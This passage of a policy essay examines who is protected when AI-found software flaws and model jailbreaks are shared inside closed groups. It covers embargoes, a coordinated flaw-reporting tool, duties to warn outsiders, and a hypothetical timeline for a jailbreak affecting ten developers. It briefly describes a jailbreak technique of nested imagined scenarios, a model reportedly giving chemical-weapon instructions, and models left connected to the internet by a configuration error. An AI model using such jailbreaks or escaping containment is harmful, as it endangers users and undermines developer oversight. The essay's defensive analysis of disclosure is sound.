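That evidence is mildly reassuring about ordinary software. The number of flaws in Glasswing firms' software with public attack code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of flaws published, but the number that attackers exploited stayed about the same. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited time and choose the flaws that offer the best return. AI tools could ease that limit, which would leave outsiders less protected.

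### Missing the lessons of near misses

Anthropic published an account of an incident in which a configuration error left its models connected to the internet, so a start-up testing its own agents can check for the same error. If Anthropic had caught the error before any model reached a real target, it would have had much less reason to publish, and a start-up might have repeated the mistake.

Nobody has measured this harm, and it would be difficult to measure because outsiders can't count lessons that stay private. It may also be limited. If Thallam is right that long-established security standards could have prevented many recent failures, a start-up can avoid such failures by following those standards, without hearing about anyone's near miss. The private accounts would matter more for new kinds of behaviour that old standards do not cover, such as agents leaving one another messages.

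### Membership as a mark of quality

Companies advertise their access to restricted models. Oxide, which builds computers for data centres, announced that it had joined Glasswing and was using Mythos 5 to look for flaws throughout its code. When the British telecoms company BT joined, the trade press article *BT takes shelter under Anthropic’s Glasswing* (Baldock, 2026) presented the move as a gain in security.

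A customer who can't judge the security of two suppliers directly might reasonably prefer the one that is a member. Glasswing partners have to meet security requirements, and Mosk's results suggest that they find more of their own flaws. But Anthropic also chose partners for their reach and excluded some by nationality, so a small supplier with excellent security could lose a contract because it had not been invited to join.

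The announcements show that companies expect membership to help their reputation, but not that buyers pay more or insurers charge less. A buyer who simply counts published flaws might even conclude that members are less secure, because they now publish more than twice as many.

### Commercial advantage

Members may also learn things that help their business. For example, officials finished the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models on 1 August and then showed it to selected companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the government to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. A company that has read it can plan a release around it, while a smaller competitor has to guess what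 it contains, even if both would pass the same review.

The government could publish the framework's procedures while keeping its tests for dangerous abilities secret. A description of who must submit what, and when, would give attackers little help, unlike details of an unfixed flaw.

Critics also object to the concentration of capable models themselves. Preset, a company that builds on open-source software, describes the worst outcome as "powerful AI, controlled by the fewest possible hands". In a July statement, 32 technology companies and industry groups argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories. All three belong to the FMF, so the statement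 is poor evidence of what excluded companies think. The signatories also concede that nobody can recall published weights, so attackers would get the same models as defenders.

The effect on independent researchers is easier to measure, because public records usually credit whoever found a flaw. Many of these researchers earn bounties from the companies whose products they examine. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had no access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one who had never worked on it. Such a researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other vendors outside China.

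The researchers therefore seem to have taken their work elsewhere rather than stopped. The loss was small in absolute terms, since even those who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. However, the records count flaws rather than income, so a researcher who now finds more flaws for smaller bounties could still be worse off.

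### Repairs that reach everyone

When a member gets a fix adopted "upstream", in the original project from which others take their code, every later copy includes it. Users who have never heard of the member are protected once they update. The hypothetical hospital would benefit in this way if one of the six companies helped to fix the shared library.

Mosk finds that this route kept working after the launch. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, whose security teams he treats as having no access to the model, still took a median of one day after publication to ship repairs for flaws in Glasswing firms' software. He can rule out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points in the share repaired within 90 days. Red Hat is an imperfect example of an outsider, since its owner, IBM, joined Glasswing in May. Software companies in Glasswing also took no longer than before to repair flaws reported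 through the Zero Day Initiative, so their own discoveries do not seem to have delayed their work on outsiders' reports.

Non-members' code may also be getting more attention. The researchers who moved away from Glasswing firms' products found flaws in other vendors' products, giving those vendors a chance to fix them. Mythos has also helped some projects outside Glasswing, including curl, in which it found a real vulnerability.

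In *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), a PHP Foundation engineer describes scanning PHP packages for flaws and working directly with maintainers who asked for help. The engineer focused on showing how to trigger each suspected flaw, while the maintainers decided whether it was a security problem and disclosed it on their own schedule. This approach avoids sending volunteers many unexplained reports with a deadline.

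These benefits arrive only once a flaw is fixed. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. This overstates the delay, because the 10,000 came from about 50 partners and some probably affected internal systems that outsiders never use. Even so, software that non-members run may still contain many flaws that partners know about.

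Adopting a repair upstream also takes work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out that the public can't tell from a list of findings whether a model has reduced total security work or just moved it to maintainers. A repair inside a closed model has no upstream project. If OpenAI trains its model to resist a jailbreak, a start-up that trained its own model gets nothing from the change.

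### Protection through suppliers

Many small AI companies are outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) but still benefit from what it does, because they build on a larger developer's model. A start-up that rents OpenAI's model, for example, would get OpenAI's stronger safeguards without having to do anything. Start-ups that train or host their own models have the most reason to worry.

Similarly, a web hosting customer's protection depends on the service they have bought. Jadin reports that Reclaim's staff upgraded managed sites that were running old versions of PHP. Customers who ran PHP on the company's more flexible cloud service had to install the repaired version themselves.

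Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Curtain*, studied how hosting companies handle notices about vulnerabilities. They observe that the share of problems fixed after such notices is consistently low, even though earlier researchers had worked on the wording, the sender's reputation and the channel. The finding may not apply to embargoed flaws, because a bulk notice from an unfamiliar researcher is easier to ignore than a private call from the maker of the software. But it suggests that telling more organisations earlier will not by itself protect their customers.

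### When free-riding is the purpose

Outsiders also avoid the dues, staff time and reporting duties that burden small members most. A hospital that installs a repair doesn't pay for the search that led to it, either. Anthropic's listed price for Glasswing participants was $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. At those prices, reading 100 million tokens and writing 10 million would cost $3,750 before any credits.

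Security repairs are published so that organisations can use them without contributing to them. A hospital that installs one does not stop anyone else from using it, and each updated server leaves attackers with fewer machines to take over. Charging for repairs would raise a little money but leave more systems exposed.

Free-riding becomes a problem when too few people pay for the work. PHP's 2024 flaw went unfixed partly because few developers knew the relevant code well enough, and those who did had many other responsibilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation now wants companies that depend on PHP to fund its security. Suppose a repair costs $100,000 and protects a million sites. Collecting ten cents from each site would be impractical, but 20 large companies could easily pay $5,000 each. If each company waits for the others to pay, all the sites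 stay exposed, including the companies' own.

A second problem is free-riding inside sharing groups. *Making the case for a unified threat intelligence model*, a TechRadar opinion piece, cites a survey in which 70% of respondents thought they could share more and 53% said their organisation did not work with an ISAC at all. Some of those organisations probably have useful information and are withholding it, while others may have nothing to contribute and no one to read the alerts. Only the first group's free-riding is a concern, but the survey results don't show which organisations belong to which group.

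A sensible test is therefore whether the outsider could contribute something that others need. Unlike most rural clinics, a cloud company with thousands of servers usually could. A scheme that withheld repairs until a clinic contributed would defeat its purpose.

### Whether outsiders are owed a warning

So far the question has been who gains and who loses. Some outsiders also have a complaint about fairness, which does not depend on the total. It can be set out as follows:

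1. An organisation's own system puts other people or organisations in danger.
2. The organisation knows about the danger and they do not.
3. A warning would help them, at modest cost and without creating a greater danger for others.
4. Anyone who endangers others and can safely warn them at modest cost ought to do so.
5. Membership of a group does not change any of this.

If all five are true, the organisation owes the warning to members and non-members alike.

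The argument depends mostly on the third premise. When an agent has broken into one company's accounts, the agent's operator can tell that company privately and has little reason to wait. But when a flaw affects thousands of unknown users, a warning to all of them also reaches attackers. The duty in that case is to repair the flaw quickly and to warn everyone as soon as a warning would do more good than harm. An embargo can satisfy that duty unless it is used to keep a finished repair secret for the convenience of members.

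The fifth premise is true only with a qualification. Membership can be evidence that an organisation will keep a secret, which helps determine whether an early warning is safe, but not whether the organisation deserves protection. The argument that outsiders chose not to join and should accept the result is fair when applied to a large company that wants a group's analysis without paying for it. It is much weaker when someone else's system caused the danger, and it fails for organisations that were refused membership or were never eligible.

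This duty is narrower than a general duty to share. The first premise separates them, as four cases show.

| Case | Does the organisation's own system cause the danger? | What it owes outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Its agent has entered another company's accounts | Yes | An immediate private warning |
| Its software has a flaw, and thousands of unknown users run it | Yes | A quick repair, then a public warning |
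| A jailbreak of its model also works on a start-up's model | No, because the start-up's model has its own weakness | A warning only if there is a general duty to share |
| Its new model can find flaws in other people's software | Partly, because an attacker would have to misuse it | Disputed |

A general duty to share would rest on the ability to help rather than on responsibility for the danger. Pam Lindemoen of the retail centre expressed something like it when she told large companies in such groups, "I almost feel like it's your duty to help the smaller teams", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Most people would accept such a duty when helping is easy, but it competes with the helper's other obligations and leaves open which of thousands of small teams should come first. The duty to warn the victims of one's own system is more definite, because it is clear who must act and whom they must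 tell.

Existing practice recognises the difference to some extent. SAFE's draft would have members notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and does not limit this to SAFE members. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes identifying and notifying victims among the actions that the agency and its partners may take. Neither document creates a legal duty to notify.

The argument faces two serious objections. The first is that it could burden volunteers who give their software away. The fourth premise requires only warnings that impose a modest burden, so a volunteer might owe users a short public notice but not months of unpaid repair work. A company that earns money from the same software can be expected to do more. The second objection is that a duty based on knowledge gives organisations a reason not to look for harm, because a developer that never monitors its agents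 would never know whom to warn. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that anyone who runs a dangerous system must take reasonable care to notice the harm it does.

The last case in the table is the hardest. Releasing a model that can find flaws increases the danger to people who have no connection with the developer, and Glasswing gave some of them a head start. The exclusion of Chinese firms also affects those firms' customers, who may live anywhere. Mosk notes that the exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers assemble into large networks of infected devices. Attackers can use those networks against anyone, including Glasswing's members.

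Anthropic could reply that China's 48-hour rule would require a firm using the model to report any flaws it found in its own products to the government. That is a good reason to refuse the firm access to the model, but a much weaker reason to withhold a warning about a particular flaw in its router. The firm cannot repair the flaw without knowing about it, and the people at risk include everyone who owns the router.

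## Proposals for reaching those outside

Each proposal for helping outsiders changes one feature of an existing arrangement, such as who is told first, how long the information stays secret or how much membership costs. No proposal suits every outsider, because the hypothetical hospital needs a finished fix, while a start-up that trains its own model needs the warning.

### Admission by role

A group could admit any organisation, whatever its size, that can repair a flaw or pass the repair on. The linux-distros list already works roughly this way for operating systems. For jailbreaks, an applicant would qualify if it could retrain an affected model or filter its inputs. This rule would admit a 30-person developer with its own model but exclude a much larger company that only rents models.

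Admitting organisations by role would help capable developers that are too small to join a closed group. However, more organisations would know of each flaw, which would reduce secrecy somewhat, and someone would have to check applicants' claims. A useful role also does not guarantee good conduct, as Chainguard's early release of PHP's fix showed.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reciprocity rule under which developers would receive safety information only if they also contribute it, to prevent free-riding. A small developer could qualify by sharing its test results or near misses, but one with no staff to run tests might get nothing, even if a jailbreak that others had reported also worked on its model. Independent experts in universities and civil society would receive similar information and advise governments in return.

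Reciprocity, where only contributors receive information, seems better suited to analysis than to urgent warnings. A group loses little by limiting its trend reports to contributors, but withholding a warning exposes the non-contributor's users as well as the non-contributor.

### Fixed deadlines and public summaries

Under a fixed maximum embargo, the parties agree at the start on a date after which the finder may publish, whether or not a repair exists. This stops a vendor from delaying indefinitely and members from keeping a finished repair secret for their own convenience. It also gives a jailbreak embargo an end date, so nobody has to decide how much resistance is enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a limited embargo for jailbreaks but do not propose a length.

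The main drawback of a deadline is that some flaws would become public before they are fixed. With PHP2Shell, a deadline might have ended the stalemate that began in 2024, but a short one in August 2026 would have forced publication without a fix. Two deadlines would work better than one: a few days once a fix is ready, and a longer period, extendable for good reason, while developers are still writing it.

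A public summary due on a set date would reach outsiders who might otherwise never hear of a flaw. It would describe the problem and what users can do, but leave out the working attack. CERT/CC's April 2025 notice about two jailbreaks did roughly this. It described one technique, which places an imagined scenario inside another, without printing the prompts. Even that much detail helps a skilled attacker get started, so publishing a summary gives up some secrecy.

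The confusion over PHP2Shell suggests what a summary should contain. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), people running websites spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patched version and how to confirm it had installed. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the rumours were right about the severity but got most of the details wrong and missed the real stopgap, although another core developer had warned that only patching would work.

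A coordinator could avoid some of this by drafting the summary on the first day of an embargo and publishing it immediately if the secret leaked. That would take a few hours and add little risk.

### Notice through hosts, repositories and distributors

A finder or vendor can also give early notice to the web hosts and software distributors that small organisations rely on. React2Shell was a large test of this approach in late 2025. It was a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, that could let an attacker run code on a server.

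Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, says he reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November and that React and the hosting company Vercel published it with a patch on 3 December. Some hosts had protections in place that day, which suggests they had heard about the flaw earlier. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists rules that blocked attacks for both free and paying customers. A small site behind Cloudflare could therefore get some protection before its owner read about the flaw.

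The protection had limits. A working attack was circulating about 30 hours after publication, and Cloudflare had to add rules to block attackers who got around its first ones. CyberScoop reported that Palo Alto Networks had confirmed attacks on more than 60 organisations by mid-December. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the hosts prevented.

React (2025) used the same route for two related flaws a few days later. It notified hosts and affected open-source projects on 8 December, the hosts had protections working by 10 December, and React disclosed the flaws publicly on 11 December. The three days' notice gave the hosts enough time to act and was short enough to limit leaks.

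A warning to hosts can still reveal a flaw. cPanel's warning to hosting companies in April 2026 was on a page anyone could open, according to rfxn, which published MacDonald's field notes. The patched software came out about four hours later. rfxn's engineers used it to work out the underlying flaw that evening, almost a day before the public record appeared, and attackers could have done the same.

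Model repositories, the websites from which people download models, could similarly put a warning on an affected model's page and point users to a safer version. This would help honest users of published weights, but it would not stop someone who wanted the unsafe version and already had a copy. The idea seems largely untested.

### Fees scaled to size

Lower fees for small members add no risk to secrecy beyond what any new member brings. If a 30-person developer paid the IT-ISAC the same amount per employee as a 3,000-person company at the highest membership level, its dues would fall from $3,000 a year to $250. The centre could recover the difference by raising one large member's dues by 11%.

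Lower dues would not fund staff to read the alerts, and few eligible local bodies joined MS-ISAC even when the state paid for their membership. A discount would probably help most if members also received fewer, more relevant alerts.

### One report for every affected developer

A neutral coordinator, which belongs to none of the affected companies, takes one report and sends it to all of them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a detailed plan for one, from a paper with 34 authors. The plan has three main parts and is meant especially for "transferable" flaws, such as jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

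**Standard flaw reports** would give every recipient the same information: which system the researcher tested and when, what went wrong, how to reproduce it, and which of the developer's policies the flaw violates. Models don't answer the same way every time, so the report should also state how often the bad output appears, to distinguish a jailbreak that works on 80 of 100 attempts from one that works on 2.

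**Legal protection** would cover researchers who act in good faith. A developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and ordinary safety testing could breach those terms if they are read broadly. Developers would publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher had broken those rules. They would also accept anonymous reports and offer bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws.

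**A Disclosure Coordination Center** would forward reports to everyone who could help fix the reported flaw, including model developers, suppliers of training data, model repositories, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

With such a centre, the finder would no longer have to work out who else is affected. However, a transferable flaw is riskier to report before anyone has fixed it, because one leak exposes every system that shares the flaw. The centre would also need staff who could judge reports and negotiate with companies.

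### What has been built since

The team has since built most of the form and a small part of the forwarding. Their tool, FLARE-AI, begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Other reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. They then choose recipients from a list that the tool has partly selected.

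Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. They released their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, on 1 July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool gets more flaws reported or fixed.

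FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so attackers can't steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it. But without stored reports, it can't follow up with slow developers or decide when to publish, so a body such as CERT/CC would still have to do that. Longpre and colleagues also warn that large companies will find it easier to connect their systems to the tool's machine-readable reports. Small developers could still receive reports by email, which the tool also supports.

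Legal protection has improved less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe one good example, an Anthropic channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies. However, it pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Other companies may not respond to reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence that its model had given instructions for making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

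In June 2026 three members of Congress introduced a bill, the U.S. House's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), to support voluntary reporting. A revised text, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop common definitions and a national database of AI flaws. Its definition of a flaw closely matches FLARE-AI's. It would also have the institute consider how to pass reports on, but would not require anyone to warn the affected developers.

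### A jailbreak that affects ten developers

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak on day 0 that works on ten developers' models. Six of the developers are large and belong to a closed group. The other four are small and do not. The times are invented and rest on these assumptions:

- A large developer needs 15 days to block the jailbreak, and a small one needs 30.
- In the closed group, the researcher tells one member, which tells the other five on day 5.
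- The small developers outside the group learn of the jailbreak on day 90, when attackers use it on their models.
- A neutral coordinator takes three days to check the report and identify the affected models, then tells all ten developers.

| Who learns | Closed group | Neutral coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| First large developer | Full method on day 0, blocked by day 15 | Full method on day 3, blocked by day 18 |
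| Five other large developers | Full method on day 5, blocked by day 20 | Full method on day 3, blocked by day 18 |
| Four small developers | The attack itself on day 90, blocked by day 120 | Full method on day 3, blocked by day 33 |
| The public | No set date | General summary on day 45 |

With the coordinator, the first developer loses three days, but the small developers get protection 87 days sooner. They benefit only if someone tries the jailbreak on their models. Otherwise, the closed group's silence would have done them no harm.

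The coordinator also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the risk of at least one leak rises from 3% with the six members to about 5% with all ten developers and the coordinator. If each small developer were ten times as likely to leak as a large one, the risk would be about 21%, and the large developers might reasonably object.

One compromise is to tell the small developers on day 18, when the large ones have finished. The small developers would then block the jailbreak by day 48, 72 days sooner than under the closed group, and a leak by one of them could no longer hurt the large developers. The coordinator would have to delay the public summary by at least three days. It could also send the small developers a ready-made filter, which would save them work and might reveal less than the full method.

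If one of the four publishes its model's weights, it can fix only new versions. Attackers would then learn from the summary that old copies are worth trying, so before the summary comes out, the coordinator should warn companies that host the model.

CERT/CC's handling of the two jailbreaks in 2025 was less consistent. It told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days' warning and X 17. The notice names Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date for notifying Microsoft. Of the seven companies it lists, only DeepSeek provided a statement, calling the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's design. The others may still have acted, since CERT/CC says various companies changed their services.

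All of these companies are well known. A coordinator would find it harder to identify four small developers among hundreds, and testing every model for every report would be slow. Small developers could make this easier by registering a contact and running the coordinator's test themselves.

### Existing centres or a new one

The IT-ISAC opposes the government's plan for a separate AI-ISAC. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that no other single method, such as phishing, has its own centre. Existing centres look at all the threats to an industry together and know how an attack would affect their own members. The IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats in its committees, and the government could send the centres what it knows today.

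The argument is strong for attacks that use AI. A hospital needs to know how an attack affects its equipment, and Health-ISAC is better placed than a new body to explain that. The argument is weaker for flaws in AI models themselves, because warnings about them need to reach everyone who trains or hosts an affected model, and some of those developers belong to no information-sharing centre.

A coordinator for model flaws could deal with developers, then give finished warnings to the existing centres for hospitals, banks and utilities. This would save the coordinator from having to learn how every industry works, and organisations such as hospitals would not have to join anything new.

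### The open letter on cyber defence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned on 27 August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). TechInformed later counted more than 150 signatories, including Google and Hugging Face.

Much of OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* concerns organisations that can't afford good security. The signatories ask governments to pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. They want hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get defensive AI, authorised testing and practical help. They also ask security companies to help infrastructure operators install tools and check that repairs work.

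Frontier companies should provide access to models, "significant funding", training and practical support, especially for infrastructure operators with few resources. They should also invest in private disclosure and share tools and threat assessments with governments, security partners and open-source maintainers.

The companies have endorsed these recommendations, but the letter contains no amounts, deadlines or way to check whether anyone follows them. It does suggest that security companies measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Frontier companies could publish the same figures for the small organisations they help.

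The letter would do more for the hospital than for the four small developers in the example. More money and practical help could get the hospital's repairs installed sooner. But the signatories do not promise to tell small AI developers about jailbreaks that also work on their models.
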